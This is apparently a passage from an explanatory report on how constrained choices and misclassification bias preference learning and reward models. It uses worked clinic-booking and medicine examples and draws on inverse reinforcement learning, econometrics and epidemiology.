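The arithmetic works equally well in both cases, but offering taxis today would not reveal the larger number, because the 12 patients would turn them down. The service could estimate it from people who have always lived near the clinic, provided they resemble the distant patients in everything else that affects preference. They may not, if people who value clinics tend to move closer to them. The service could also provide taxis for a year and see whether the 12 regain their interest, but a year of easy visits might also create a taste for the clinic in people who never had one.

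Thin air at high altitude lowers the oxygen in a person's blood, so an oximeter's low reading there is correct, and adjusting it would make it less accurate. In the same way, the long journey has changed what the 12 patients want, and their bookings record this correctly. Whether the change was bad for them is a separate question about the effects of past constraints. Bias analysis can include that question only after someone specifies the different past in which the patients' preferences would have been the true ones.

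### When the question creates the answer

For some choices there may be no settled preference to misclassify. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct preferences when asked, from whatever considerations seem relevant then. Ghafouri and colleagues apply this to the raters who train language models, and cite earlier experiments in which people chose A over B but rated B higher. People also respond differently to the same treatment when its 90% survival rate is described as a 10% mortality rate.

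If 60% of patients accept an operation when it is described by its survival rate and 45% accept it when it is described by its mortality rate, neither figure is more correct than the other. Defining the true preference requires specifying the wording, or an average over several wordings. Ghafouri and colleagues consider averaging reasonable for a rater who picks A in 75% of contexts because different legitimate considerations come to mind. They call that a weak preference, which a reward model can learn from. They would exclude variation caused by the order of the answers on the screen, or by a rater having no view at all.

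Asking people again does not always reveal their true preference either. Kanwal and Tran review experiments in which people valued an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. A second measurement may therefore match the first because making the first choice changed the person's preference.

### Three targets for one choice of medicine

Developers can make the disagreement about true preferences more manageable by stating which conditions of choice define their target and why those conditions suit the decision. The target could be, for example, the choice people make under their present limits, the choice they would make with one named limit removed, or the choice they would make after information and reflection.

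Suppose two medicines treat the same long-term illness. One costs the patient $10 a month and causes drowsiness, and the other costs $150 a month and does not. Out of 100 patients, 20 buy the $150 medicine. If both cost $10, 70 would choose it. If a pharmacist also explained that the drowsiness usually fades within two weeks and gave everyone time to think, 50 would choose it. The reward gaps in the table are calculated from these invented numbers using the Bradley–Terry formula.

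| Target preference | Conditions | Patients choosing the expensive medicine | Reward gap, expensive minus cheap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice under present limits | Today's prices and incomes | 20 of 100 | −1.39 |
| Choice with one limit removed | Both medicines cost $10 | 70 of 100 | +0.85 |
| Choice after information and reflection | Both cost $10, and patients have heard the evidence and considered it | 50 of 100 | 0 |

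An assistant advising a patient on what to buy this week needs to learn from the first row, because it cannot change the price. If it learned from the second, it would favour the expensive medicine on average, even though 50 people would take it at $10 but will not pay $150. Some of them might leave the pharmacy with nothing.

A health insurer deciding which medicines to cover needs to know what patients would choose if the medicines cost them the same. In the sales record, four patients in five choose the cheap medicine, partly because the insurer does not cover the expensive one. An assistant that treated this record as the patients' true preference would advise the insurer that coverage is unnecessary, and so help to preserve the limit that helped produce the data.

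The second row does not settle the insurer's decision, because someone still has to pay the extra $140 a month. People often choose the more expensive option when someone else pays. Removing the price therefore removes the effect of some patients being poor, but it also removes the judgment of others who could pay but do not think the benefit is worth $140. An insurer that wanted to correct only for poverty could ask what patients would choose at today's prices if they had an average income. This fourth target would probably give a number between 20 and 70.

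Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) contrast revealed preferences with considered preferences, which are the choices people would make with adequate information, more options and enough self-control. Combining these conditions can hide which of them matters. The medicine example shows a net rise of 30 patients from the first row to the last, made up of a rise of 50 from removing the price difference and a fall of 20 from the pharmacist's explanation. Separating the two effects is useful because the insurer can act on the price and the pharmacist on the explanation.

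Gabriel points out, following David Hume, that even a fully informed and rational person can want things that harm themselves or others. Gabriel therefore also considers aligning AI with people's well-being, including goods such as health, security and education, though well-being is not itself a preference.

Paid raters' labels may not measure any of the three targets. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) summarizes an argument by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that raters judge whether an answer meets a standard in a particular context, rather than revealing what the eventual users want.

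### The objection from paternalism

Correcting a recorded choice means replacing what people did with an estimate of what they would have done. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) asks whether the "true" values behind such corrections correspond to anything real, and whether correcting might discard valuable information. It also raises the possibility that a developer could deliberately remove inconvenient feedback by calling it distorted. For example, a health service that wanted to close clinics could claim that patients book clinic visits out of habit, and "correct" the bookings to remote consultations. Gabriel makes a milder version of this point about informed preferences, which require a developer to look at behaviour through a "corrective lens", so that the method is no longer purely empirical.

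One reply is that training on an uncorrected log also involves a decision about which preference to learn. A developer who trains on raw bookings has taken what people choose under present limits as the target, perhaps without noticing. Gabriel argues more generally that nobody can work out what AI ought to do merely by studying what people do. Leaving the data alone is therefore not neutral, but that does not justify any particular correction.

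How paternalistic a correction is depends on what it corrects for. Removing the cost of travel leaves the patients' own judgement intact, and the health service can test its estimate by offering taxis and letting them decide. Baber similarly describes the aim as giving people more options so that they can satisfy preferences they already have. Correcting for missing information is more intrusive, because someone has to decide which facts matter and how much reflection is enough. It would be most intrusive to override the 12 patients who sincerely no longer want the clinic, on the grounds that they would have wanted it if their lives had been different.

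In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, Khader proposes that institutions start with a deliberately vague and minimal idea of flourishing, then work out with the people affected what it means for them and what should change. For the booking assistant, this would mean asking distant patients whether the journey keeps them away, and whether they want the service to plan as if they didn't have to make it. Khader concedes that some people may not prefer flourishing even after such discussions, and treats these as the hard cases for her theory. A reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* wonders why a reasonable choice made under bad conditions should count as an adaptive preference at all, since nothing is wrong with the preference and only the conditions need to change.

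*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) would rely less on preferences of any kind. It proposes that AI systems aim to be competent within fixed requirements of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and adapt to people's values only where those requirements allow it. This would protect a patient from being misled about the two medicines, but the insurer still wouldn't know which one patients want, and somebody would still have to choose the requirements.

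Asking people what they prefer can also be unreliable. Raters who hide their views from an employer may hide them from an interviewer too, although some surveys conceal individual answers to reduce this risk. Patients who have adapted to doing without the clinic may truthfully say they are content. Unlike a booking log, though, people's answers can include an objection to the correction itself. To allow this, the health service would have to keep the original bookings and tell patients which limit it had removed from its estimate, so that those who simply like remote consultations could say so.

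## What goes wrong when the learner misjudges the available options?

After choosing a target preference, such as the booking a patient would make if travel were easy, a developer still has to decide which options each patient had on the day. Preference-learning researchers usually account for constraints in this decision. If a distant patient had only one option and the learner assumes two, the learner has the wrong choice set. An epidemiologist would describe the result as low sensitivity in the booking record. The choice-set view instead places the error in the learner's assumptions about the patient, which a developer may be able to change.

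### An option the patient never had

The choice rule introduced earlier, in which better options are more likely but not certain to be chosen, is called noisily rational. Written out in full for an option c with reward r(c) in a choice set C, it is

P(c | C) = e^(β r(c)) / Σ e^(β r(c′)), with the sum taken over every option c′ in C

The choice set matters because the denominator sums over every option in C. Adding an option makes the denominator larger and the recorded choice less probable, so the learner has to adjust the rewards to explain why the person passed over the extra option.

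Suppose 100 patients live far from the clinic, 60 of them prefer the clinic to a remote appointment, and 40 of the 100 can travel, with ability to travel unrelated to preference. The log contains 24 clinic bookings and 76 remote ones. With β equal to 1, a learner that assumes everyone had both options infers a reward gap of ln(24/76) ≈ −1.15, a clear dislike of the clinic. A learner with data on who can travel assigns the other 60 patients only the remote option, so their bookings don't affect the estimate. The remaining 24 clinic bookings and 16 remote ones give a gap of ln(24/16) ≈ 0.41, which matches the 60 to 40 split in preferences.

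Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2020) derive the size of this error for any number of options in *A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity*. Suppose the learner assumes a set S that is too large, and π is the probability that the person would pick one of the truly available options if all of S were on offer. The true probability of the recorded choice is then the learner's probability divided by π. For a patient who cannot travel, the remote booking is the only available option, so π and the two-option model's probability of a remote booking are both 0.4, and dividing one by the other gives the correct value of 1. The mistake hardly matters when the missing option is unappealing, because π is then close to 1, and it matters most when the constraint removes the option people want most.

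Crawford and colleagues also simulated 1,000 people who each made ten choices among up to five options. The options had one measured feature, and its true weight in people's choices was 2. The table gives the average estimate of that weight from a model that assumed everyone always had all five options.

| What people could really choose from | Estimated weight (true value 2) |
|---|---|
| Everyone had all five options | 2.01 |
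| 30% lacked one option, picked at random | 1.48 |
| 50% lacked one option, picked at random | 1.28 |
| 30% had only two options | 0.86 |
| 10% lacked their best option, which was far better than the next | 1.26 |

Removing the best option from a tenth of the people distorted the estimate about as much as removing a random option from half of them. In the second case, a more flexible model that let the weight vary from person to person got the average almost exactly right. But it estimated a standard deviation of 0.89 between people, although they all had the same weight, so a difference in access appeared as a difference in taste. In most of these simulations, options disappeared at random, which mainly made people look less interested in the feature than they were. Distance always removes the same option, so it distorts the estimated reward for the clinic itself and can change that reward's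 sign.

Under this choice rule, a researcher who makes the opposite mistake and leaves out options people did have can still recover their preferences. Daniel McFadden showed this in 1978. The result holds because the ratio between the probabilities of choosing any two options does not depend on what else is available.

### When the learner infers the opposite of the truth

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) is the main study of this problem in AI. It gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, duller-looking pack that holds more. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

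"Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference" sorts these errors by whether the person could have taken the best option, and by how the robot's assumed choice set differs from the real one. In class B, the robot's set includes a best option that the person lacked. There is no class B1, in which the robot would only leave options out, because such a robot cannot include an option that the person lacked.

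| Class | Was the best option open to the person? | The robot's assumed choice set | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Leaves out options the person had | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | Adds options the person lacked | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Leaves some out and adds others | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | Adds options the person lacked | 0.228 |
| B3 | No | Leaves some out and adds others | 2.059 |

The figures come from four simulated grids of 20 by 20 squares, some of which contained lava. A robot started in one corner and had 35 steps to reach a goal in the opposite one. The true reward combined a value for reaching the goal, a value for touching lava, and a fixed amount for every step. The robot knew the value of the goal but not the other two. A simulated person demonstrated the best route in their own choice set, and the robot updated its beliefs using the noisily rational rule. Regret is the reward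 lost by acting on beliefs formed with the wrong choice set rather than the right one. It can be negative because a wrong assumption sometimes leads to a better guess.

Freedman and colleagues ran 24 trials for each of the five classes, and the median regret was zero in every class. The high mean for B3 comes from a few very bad trials, the worst with a regret of 24.7. The experiment shows that a wrong choice set can lead to very high regret, but the averages depend on the researchers' decision to generate the sets at random. In a separate grid, they used a more natural limitation, in which the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal and so overlooked one that avoided lava altogether. The robot treated that route as one the person had rejected, and the regret was 0.666.

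The worst trials happen when the person's choice is the worst option in the robot's assumed set. In one illustration, the person had two poor routes, both long and full of lava, and picked the one with slightly less lava. The true reward penalised both lava and extra steps. A robot in class B3 assumed a set in which every other route was shorter and had less lava, so it wrongly inferred that the person preferred lava and long routes. A robot in class B2, whose assumed set also included the second poor route, correctly inferred from the same demonstration that the person wanted to avoid lava, but still wrongly inferred a preference for long routes.

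Knowing every option the person had therefore gives some protection, because the choice must beat at least one of them, but only if the person had at least two options. A distant patient who could not travel had only the remote booking. If the learner assumes the patient could choose between clinic and remote, this is a B2 error, because the learner's set contains the patient's one real option. However, the patient had no worse option for the booking to beat. If the patient prefers the clinic, the remote booking is the worst option in the learner's set, and the learner's estimate moves directly away from the truth.

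More generally, a barrier that removes the person's best option always produces a B error if the learner believes the option was available. The A classes describe gaps that look harmless, such as when a patient who prefers remote consultations could not have reached the clinic anyway.

### When the error cancels out

Freedman and colleagues prove that assuming the wrong choice set causes zero expected regret if two conditions hold. First, the person having set X while the robot assumes Y must be as likely as the reverse. Second, the person must make the same choice from either set. Swapping the two sets then turns a loss into an equal gain, and since both cases are equally likely, the losses and gains cancel on average. This is why the averages for A1 and A2 are mirror images.

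Constrained choices break the second condition by definition, because the person would have chosen differently from the larger set. They probably break the first too. A developer who takes the list of options from the booking screen will often include options that patients don't have, but will seldom omit one they do have.

The study's practical advice is to assume a large choice set, which makes A2 errors more likely and B3 errors less likely. Economists would give nearly the opposite advice, because adding unavailable options biases their estimates and omitting available ones does not. Freedman and colleagues measured a robot's performance after one demonstration by a person who always took the best available route, whereas Crawford and colleagues measured estimates from thousands of noisy choices. The economists' advice seems safer for access constraints, because a larger assumed set helps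 when the best option was available to the person, and in a constrained choice it was not.

### Separating preference from availability

Economists call this the problem of unobserved choice sets. The usual starting point is a formula that Charles Manski published in 1977, which averages over all the sets a person might have had:

P(person chooses j) = Σ P(j | C) × P(person has set C), with the sum taken over every possible set C

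For the distant patients, the probability of a clinic booking is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.24. The first term covers those who can travel and the second those who cannot. The probability would also be 24% if 80% of patients could travel and 30% preferred the clinic, or if everyone could travel and 24% preferred it. The formula is correct, but the booking rate alone cannot determine both how many patients can travel and how many prefer the clinic. The formula also becomes unwieldy with more options, since it needs a term for each possible set and ten options can form 1,023 sets.

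To choose among these explanations, economists have mostly relied on surveys that ask people which options they considered, or on something that changes which options are available without changing what people prefer. A change to a bus timetable might do this, if patients who gain a bus are otherwise like those who do not. In *What do Consumers Consider Before they Choose*, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021) developed a method that needs neither and instead uses how people respond to prices.

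In the simplest version of their model, each consumer has a default, such as last year's insurance plan. A fraction μ of consumers compare all the plans, and the rest keep the default without looking. The value of μ depends on the price of the default but not on the prices of its rivals. The argument then has four steps:

1. Among people who compare everything, price effects are symmetric. A $1 rise in the default's price sends as many people to a rival as a $1 rise in the rival's price sends to the default. Standard choice models have this property as long as a dollar matters equally whichever plan it is spent on.
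2. In the whole population, a rise in the rival's price affects only the people who were already comparing. A rise in the default's price affects them too, but it also prompts some inattentive people to start comparing, and some of those switch to the rival.
3. The difference between the two effects is therefore due to the newly attentive. Dividing it by the rival's market share gives the proportional increase in μ for each extra dollar on the default.
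4. Adding up these increases, from today's price to one so high that everybody compares, gives the value of μ today. Dividing the rival's market share by μ gives its share among people who compare.

Suppose a rival plan has 20% of the market. Raising the default's price by $1 adds 0.6 percentage points to the rival's share, while raising the rival's price by $1 adds only 0.4 points to the default's. Dividing the 0.2-point difference by 20% shows that μ grows by 1% for each dollar added to the default's price. If μ keeps growing at that rate for another $70, at which point everyone compares plans and μ reaches 1, then μ is now e^(−0.7), or about 0.5. If everyone compared plans at current prices, the rival would have about 40% of the market, twice its observed share.

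Abaluck and Adams-Prassl tested a related model, in which each product has its own chance of being noticed, on 149 Yale students. Each student made 50 choices from random subsets of ten bookstore products at random prices, with expensive products more likely to appear, and then received one of the chosen items plus the change from $25. A conventional model that assumed all ten products were always available estimated that a $1 price rise lowered a product's reward by 0.05. With the true subsets, the estimate was 0.17. The new method, which did not use data on which products were shown, gave 0.20 or 0.16 depending on the estimation technique. Students chose expensive products more often because those products appeared more often, and the conventional model attributed these extra choices to students not much minding the price.

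This tests the statistics well, since the preferences were real and the researchers knew the true choice sets, but it is a weaker test of the assumptions about availability because the researchers generated the selections by the same rule that their model assumed. Outside the laboratory, they applied a combined model to Medicare Part D, the US prescription drug insurance programme, where over 90% of people keep their existing plan. They attributed much of this inertia to inattention. They estimated that moving everyone to a cheaper plan by default would bring almost no benefit on average, because the burden of adjusting to a new plan would offset the savings. Moving only those who would save at least $300, however, would bring large benefits by their estimate.

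The method depends on availability changing with price or some other feature of the products. If the set of patients who can travel stays the same whatever the clinic does, the two effects in step 2 are equal and the method detects nothing. It therefore works better for a medicine that people stop considering when its price rises than for a clinic that is far away.

Crawford and colleagues describe another approach, which uses each person's own past choices. If a patient booked the clinic in March and a remote consultation in June, and nothing about their access changed, both options were open on both dates. The learner can then compare only those two. In simulations where 30% of people had only two of the five options, this kept the bias below 1%, compared with 57% for a model that assumed everyone had all five. Guevara, in *A Note on "A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice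 set heterogeneity"*, objects that the survey is imprecise in its use of McFadden's result, on which the approach depends. A more practical difficulty is that people who always choose the same thing drop out of the estimate. This is right for a patient who could never reach the clinic, but it means the learner gets no information about the people whom the constraint affects most.

Most of these methods also assume that people's available options are unrelated to their unrecorded tastes. This assumption fails if patients who value the clinic move closer to it. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2021) drops the assumption and produces a range of possible answers instead of a single estimate. When applied to households' choices of car insurance deductible, the method showed that more than three in four households must have been choosing from a limited set. This conclusion is unusually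 robust because it requires no assumption about how the limits arose, but it doesn't show what the limits were.

### Inferring the constraint from behaviour

Roboticists often have the reverse problem, where they know what a robot or driver is trying to achieve and want to discover the rules it is obeying. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and Liu, 2024) defines the field as using experts' demonstrations to infer the implicit constraints they respect. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) adopts a typical method. The learner trains a policy to maximize the known reward, marks situations that the policy enters and the expert avoids as probably forbidden, and trains again.

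*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) presents a way to learn constraints from safe demonstrations alone, without trying out forbidden behaviour. If a small change to an expert's path would have earned more reward and the expert did not make it, something must have prevented it. The learner first uses the demonstrations to model how the robot moves. It then generates nearby paths that would have earned more reward and treats them as evidence of where the constraint lies. In simulated control tasks, this method recovered constraints more accurately than earlier methods that also learn from fixed data.

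The same reasoning would work for the booking log if the health service already knew that a patient preferred the clinic, since a remote booking would then reveal a barrier. The learner knows the reward in the main setting that Zhang and colleagues study, but in preference learning it has to infer the reward.

Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) try to learn preferences and constraints together in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*. They simulated two kinds of traveller on a small grid, one who liked grass and one who liked rocks, with water that neither could cross. The learner received 20 routes without being told who had taken which. It sorted them by apparent taste and estimated what each group liked. It then marked an unvisited tile as forbidden if doing so made the observed routes sufficiently more probable. Over 50 runs it found 95.5% of the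 forbidden tiles on average, and 86.9% of the tiles it marked were forbidden.

The learner marked some ordinary tiles as forbidden only because no traveller had happened to go there. The result also depends on how large an improvement the learner requires before marking a tile. Shah and colleagues warn that if it requires too little, it will treat a tile that the travellers merely disliked as forbidden. In the clinic example, the equivalent mistake would be to decide that patients who like remote consultations cannot travel.

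The method also assumes that everyone faces the same constraint and differs only in taste. In the clinic example, however, both groups have the same tastes and only one faces a barrier. The learner considers a place as a possible constraint only if nobody has visited it, so a single booking by a nearby patient would lead it to conclude that the clinic was open to everyone. It would then have to attribute the distant patients' behaviour to taste. A version that allowed for different constraints would need a way to tell who faced which.

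Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that safety constraints can make a learner recover a reward less precisely, even when the constraints are known. They also show that a learned reward carries over reliably to new constraints only if it matches the true one up to a constant. A reward that predicts today's bookings well may therefore predict badly once a new bus route opens.

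### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the question

This difficulty is not limited to any particular method. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward combined with a planner, which turns the reward into actions and includes all of the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward and produce the behaviour regardless. They have irrational people in mind, but a patient with a single option also behaves the same way whatever the reward, since every possible preference leads to the same remote booking.

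One might hope to rule out strange explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails, taking the simplicity of an explanation to be the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. At least three odd explanations are about as short as any can be:

- The person wants nothing and just behaves this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what he or she does at each moment, and does it.
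- The person wants the opposite and always picks the worst option.

Reversing both the reward and the planner of a sensible explanation also leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the explanation's length. So the explanation that a patient likes remote consultations and books them is almost the same length as the explanation that the patient hates them and always acts against their own wishes. The sensible explanation is probably longer than the odd ones because it has to specify the strength of every human bias, though this is the paper's conjecture, supported by an informal argument.

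People often work out correctly what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared assumptions about what counts as reasonable behaviour, which no amount of observation could supply. Assuming that patients usually book what they prefer, when they can, would rule out the perverse patient. But we still could not tell whether 40% of patients can travel and 60% prefer the clinic, or 80% can travel and 30% prefer it, because patients behave sensibly in both cases. The health service can distinguish the two by looking up how many patients can travel, or by testing this with an offer of transport. In this respect a physical barrier is an easier problem than an unknown bias.

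Social pressure is a harder case, because the barrier is partly in the person's mind. Cummings, Echenique and Wierman (2014), in *The Empirical Implications of Privacy-Aware Choice*, imagine Alice, who knows that someone is recording which political blogs she reads. She cares about the blog and about what her choice appears to reveal. If she picks blog b over a and c, the observer will conclude that she ranks b first, and she may be more comfortable with that conclusion than with the truth.

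Any set of choices Alice makes is compatible with any ranking of the blogs, even though the paper assumes that she always prefers to reveal less and that her ranking is stable and does not depend on who is watching. Each choice from each menu reveals a different set of comparisons, and Alice may dislike revealing some comparisons more than others, so an observer can explain every departure from a proposed ranking as a wish to avoid a particular disclosure. Designing the menus carefully does not help the observer identify her ranking. The same would hold for a rater who believes that the company is judging each answer, if we know nothing more about what the rater wants to hide.

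A stricter assumption, which can be tested, is that each blog has a fixed value to Alice and each comparison she reveals reduces that value by a fixed amount. Some patterns of choice would then be impossible, and Cummings and colleagues give a test for whether a set of choices fits the assumption. A developer could apply the same test to raters' labels. If the labels failed, the developer would know that the assumption was wrong, but passing would not show that raters weigh their answers in this way.

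## When does error in the record reverse a conclusion?

A booking log can contain many errors and still support the right conclusion. The sensitivity and specificity of a booking are enough to work out what the log will show and whether that will lead to the wrong conclusion.

### From the true share to the recorded share

Some clinic bookings come from patients who prefer the clinic and manage to book it. The rest come from patients who prefer a remote consultation but book the clinic by mistake. If p is the true share who prefer the clinic, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity, the recorded share p* is

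p* = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

Suppose that, among patients who live near the clinic, 5% of those who prefer each option book the other, so their sensitivity and specificity are both 0.95. Distant patients who prefer remote consultations book the clinic at the same 5% rate, so their specificity is also 0.95. But only half of the distant patients who prefer the clinic book it, mostly because of the journey, so their sensitivity is 0.50. As before, half the patients live near the clinic and half far away, and 60% of each group prefer the clinic, which corresponds to a true reward gap of +0.41.

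| Patients | Sensitivity | Specificity | Recorded clinic share | Fitted reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.95 | 0.95 | 57% + 2% = 59% | +0.36 |
| Distant | 0.50 | 0.95 | 30% + 2% = 32% | −0.75 |
| All | 0.725 | 0.95 | 45.5% | −0.18 |

A reward model fitted to the whole log would indicate that patients prefer remote consultations. Fitting the two groups separately would produce a spurious 27-point difference in preference between them.

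### Differences between groups, and majorities

The same formula can be rearranged as

p* = (1 − Sp) + J × p, where J = Se + Sp − 1

This J is Youden's J. When the true share rises by one point, the recorded share rises by J points. A perfect record has a J of 1. A J of 0 means the record would look the same whatever people preferred, and a negative J means clinic bookings would fall as more people came to prefer the clinic. J is 0.90 for the near patients and 0.45 for the distant ones.

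If error is nondifferential, the two groups have the same specificity and the same J. Subtracting one group's recorded share from the other's then gives

p₁* − p₂* = J × (p₁ − p₂)

A true difference of 20 points would appear as 18 points if J were 0.90 in both groups, and as 9 points if it were 0.45. The difference shrinks but keeps its direction as long as J is positive, and if there is no true difference, none appears.

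A reward model depends on something else, namely whether a share is above or below one half, because that decides which option gets the higher reward. Suppose errors are equally likely in both directions, at a rate ε. Sensitivity and specificity are then both 1 − ε, and

p* − ½ = (1 − 2ε) × (p − ½)

When ε is below one half, errors move the recorded share towards one half but leave it on the same side as the true share. The random errors that Christiano and colleagues assumed could therefore weaken the recorded preference but not reverse it.

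Unequal sensitivity and specificity remove this protection, even if the error is nondifferential. If every patient, near or distant, had a sensitivity of 0.725 and a specificity of 0.95, both groups would show a clinic share of 45.5%. A comparison of the groups would correctly find no difference, but the recorded majority would be wrong in both. In general, if J is positive, the recorded share exceeds one half only if the true share exceeds (Sp − ½) / J. With these numbers, more than two-thirds of patients would have to prefer the clinic for it to receive most of the bookings. For the distant patients in the table, the threshold is 100%, so the clinic could never win a majority of their bookings, even if all of them preferred it.

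### The rule that error hides effects

Epidemiologists usually compare groups, such as people with and without some exposure, and call the absence of any difference in their disease rates or other outcomes the "null". VanderWeele (2023), in *Measurement Error*, cites a 1954 article by Bross for an early result about a two-category exposure. If the exposure has no effect on the outcome, nondifferential misclassification of the exposure does not make a statistically significant difference more likely. If the exposure does have an effect, such misclassification biases the estimate towards the null, provided sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1.

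VanderWeele illustrates the second point with data on alcohol and breast cancer. Among women recorded as heavy drinkers, 9.5 in 1,000 developed breast cancer, compared with 6.1 in 1,000 of the others, a difference of 3.5 before rounding. If the record of drinking had a sensitivity of 68.8% and a specificity of 92.8%, the true difference was about 5.6 in 1,000.

In *Things Don't Always Go as Expected*, Whitcomb and Naimi (2020) simulated 500 studies of 5,000 people for each of 25 combinations of sensitivity and specificity. The exposure always doubled the risk of the outcome. With sensitivity and specificity both at 0.95, the average estimated risk ratio was 1.66 instead of 2. With a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.4, which makes J zero, the average was 1.00, so the exposure appeared to have no effect. With both at 0.4, it was 0.93, which made a harmful exposure look slightly protective.

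These are averages over many studies, and a single study can differ from them. With a sensitivity of 0.95 and perfect specificity, the average barely changed, but in 46% of the simulated studies the misclassified data gave a higher estimate than the correct data would have. Whitcomb and Naimi call this error rather than bias, because bias is a tendency across repeated studies. The first of five myths listed in *Reflection on modern methods* (van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold, 2020) is that large numbers compensate for measurement error. A million more bookings would bring the pooled share closer to 45.5% rather than to 60%.

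As VanderWeele points out, bias towards the null isn't cautious when the question is whether a drug has side effects, although researchers sometimes treat it as harmless on the grounds that it makes their findings cautious. The same applies to an audit of whether a booking assistant serves distant patients worse, since auditors would clear the assistant if error hid the difference.

Greenland and Gustafson (2006) argue in *Accounting for independent nondifferential misclassification does not increase certainty* that knowing error shrinks a difference does not justify more confidence in its direction. For the shares used here, if J is known, allowing for the error divides both the difference and its margin of uncertainty by J, so the evidence about direction is no stronger than before.

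### Exceptions to the rule

EFSA states the rule in its guidance "with some exceptions", and there are enough of these that the word "nondifferential" settles little by itself.

Even error that is unrelated to preference can reverse a conclusion when the misrecorded variable has more than two categories. Suppose a health service wants to know whether patients who use remote consultations come to prefer them. Among 100 patients who have had none, 10% prefer them. Among 1,000 who have had a few, 11% do, and among 1,000 who have had many, 30% do. Overall, 20.5% of users prefer remote consultations, about twice the share among non-users. Now suppose 30% of the heavy users, whatever they prefer, are wrongly recorded as non-users. The recorded non-users now number 400, and 25% of them prefer remote consultations, compared with 18.8% of recorded users, so the comparison is reversed.

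The reversal in this example came from combining light and heavy users. The overall trend from no use to heavy use is still in the correct direction. VanderWeele cites a proof by Weinberg and colleagues that nondifferential error cannot reverse such a trend if the average outcome and the average recorded exposure both rise with the true exposure.

Errors in two variables can also be connected. In *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects*, Cooper, Powers and colleagues (2026) describe people who report both an exposure and an outcome on the same questionnaire. For example, half of patients might have been offered transport and half might be satisfied with the service, with no link between the two. If one patient in five answers yes to both questions whatever the truth, 67% of those who report an offer also report being satisfied, compared with 50% of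 the others. A rater's wish to please could create false links between answers in the same way.

Several other exceptions could affect preference data:

- **Error that is only roughly nondifferential.** *How far from non-differential does exposure or disease misclassification have to be* gives examples in which approximate equality does not guarantee bias towards the null. In the clinic case, suppose 63% of near patients and 60% of distant ones prefer the clinic, specificity is 0.95 for both, and sensitivity is 0.95 and 0.90. The true gap of 3 points appears as 5.7.
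- **Scores cut into categories.** van Smeden and colleagues warn that dividing a continuous measurement into classes can turn nondifferential error into differential error. Developers do something similar when they reduce a rating to a win or a loss. Suppose ratings in two groups have the same random error, with a standard deviation of 1. A true preference of strength 2 then flips about 2% of the time, and one of strength 0.5 about 31%. The group with milder preferences has far more wrong labels.
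- **Comparisons of whole populations.** *Bias magnification in ecologic studies* explains why nondifferential error in an exposure exaggerates effects when the data points are groups rather than people. If 20% of patients in one town and 60% in another prefer the clinic, a J of 0.5 halves the recorded gap between the towns. The difference in their average satisfaction stays the same, so satisfaction appears to rise twice as fast with preference as it really does.
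- **Error in a variable used for adjustment.** If a researcher adjusts for income but the income data are poor, some of its influence remains, and van Smeden and colleagues note that this can push a result either way.

Some errors do not bias comparisons between groups. VanderWeele shows that if the outcome is a continuous score and the error is random and unrelated to the group, the average difference between groups is unaffected. Nondifferential error also leaves the ratio of two shares unchanged if specificity is perfect, because lower sensitivity then reduces both shares by the same proportion. But a majority can still be recorded as a minority. For example, with perfect specificity and a sensitivity of 0.7 in every group, a true clinic share of 60% is recorded as 42%.

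Researchers seldom do these calculations. Van Smeden and colleagues report that about half of the original research articles in leading epidemiology journals mention measurement error as a possible limitation, but that authors usually rely on rules of thumb instead of investigating its effect.

### When the error differs between groups

Error can be differential even when the recording procedure is the same for everyone. The booking software records every click in the same way, but it still misses more of the distant patients' preferences. Van Smeden and colleagues list as a myth the similar belief that measuring an exposure without knowledge of the outcome guarantees nondifferential error. Their example is family medical history. People with a strong family history of a disease may remember it more accurately, and they are also more likely to develop the disease, so the accuracy of the record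 is related to the outcome even if researchers collect the history years before the disease develops.

In medicine, too, a constraint on people's lives can cause errors in the record, much as distance does in the record of preference. IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, gives the example of women who work night shifts, who may be less likely to attend breast cancer screening. Doctors may then miss more of their cancers or diagnose them later, which would make night work look safer than it is.

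In *The Invisible Burden*, DiTosto and Mumford (2025) simulated 100,000 people to study the association between high blood pressure and uterine fibroids, which doctors often fail to diagnose. They set the specificity of diagnosis at 90% and varied its sensitivity, which in one simulation differed by racialised group. A study using an insensitive method such as self-report could find the association among White women but miss it among Black women, although it existed in both groups. A researcher could easily mistake this discrepancy for a biological difference, just as a developer could mistake the 27-point gap for a difference in taste.

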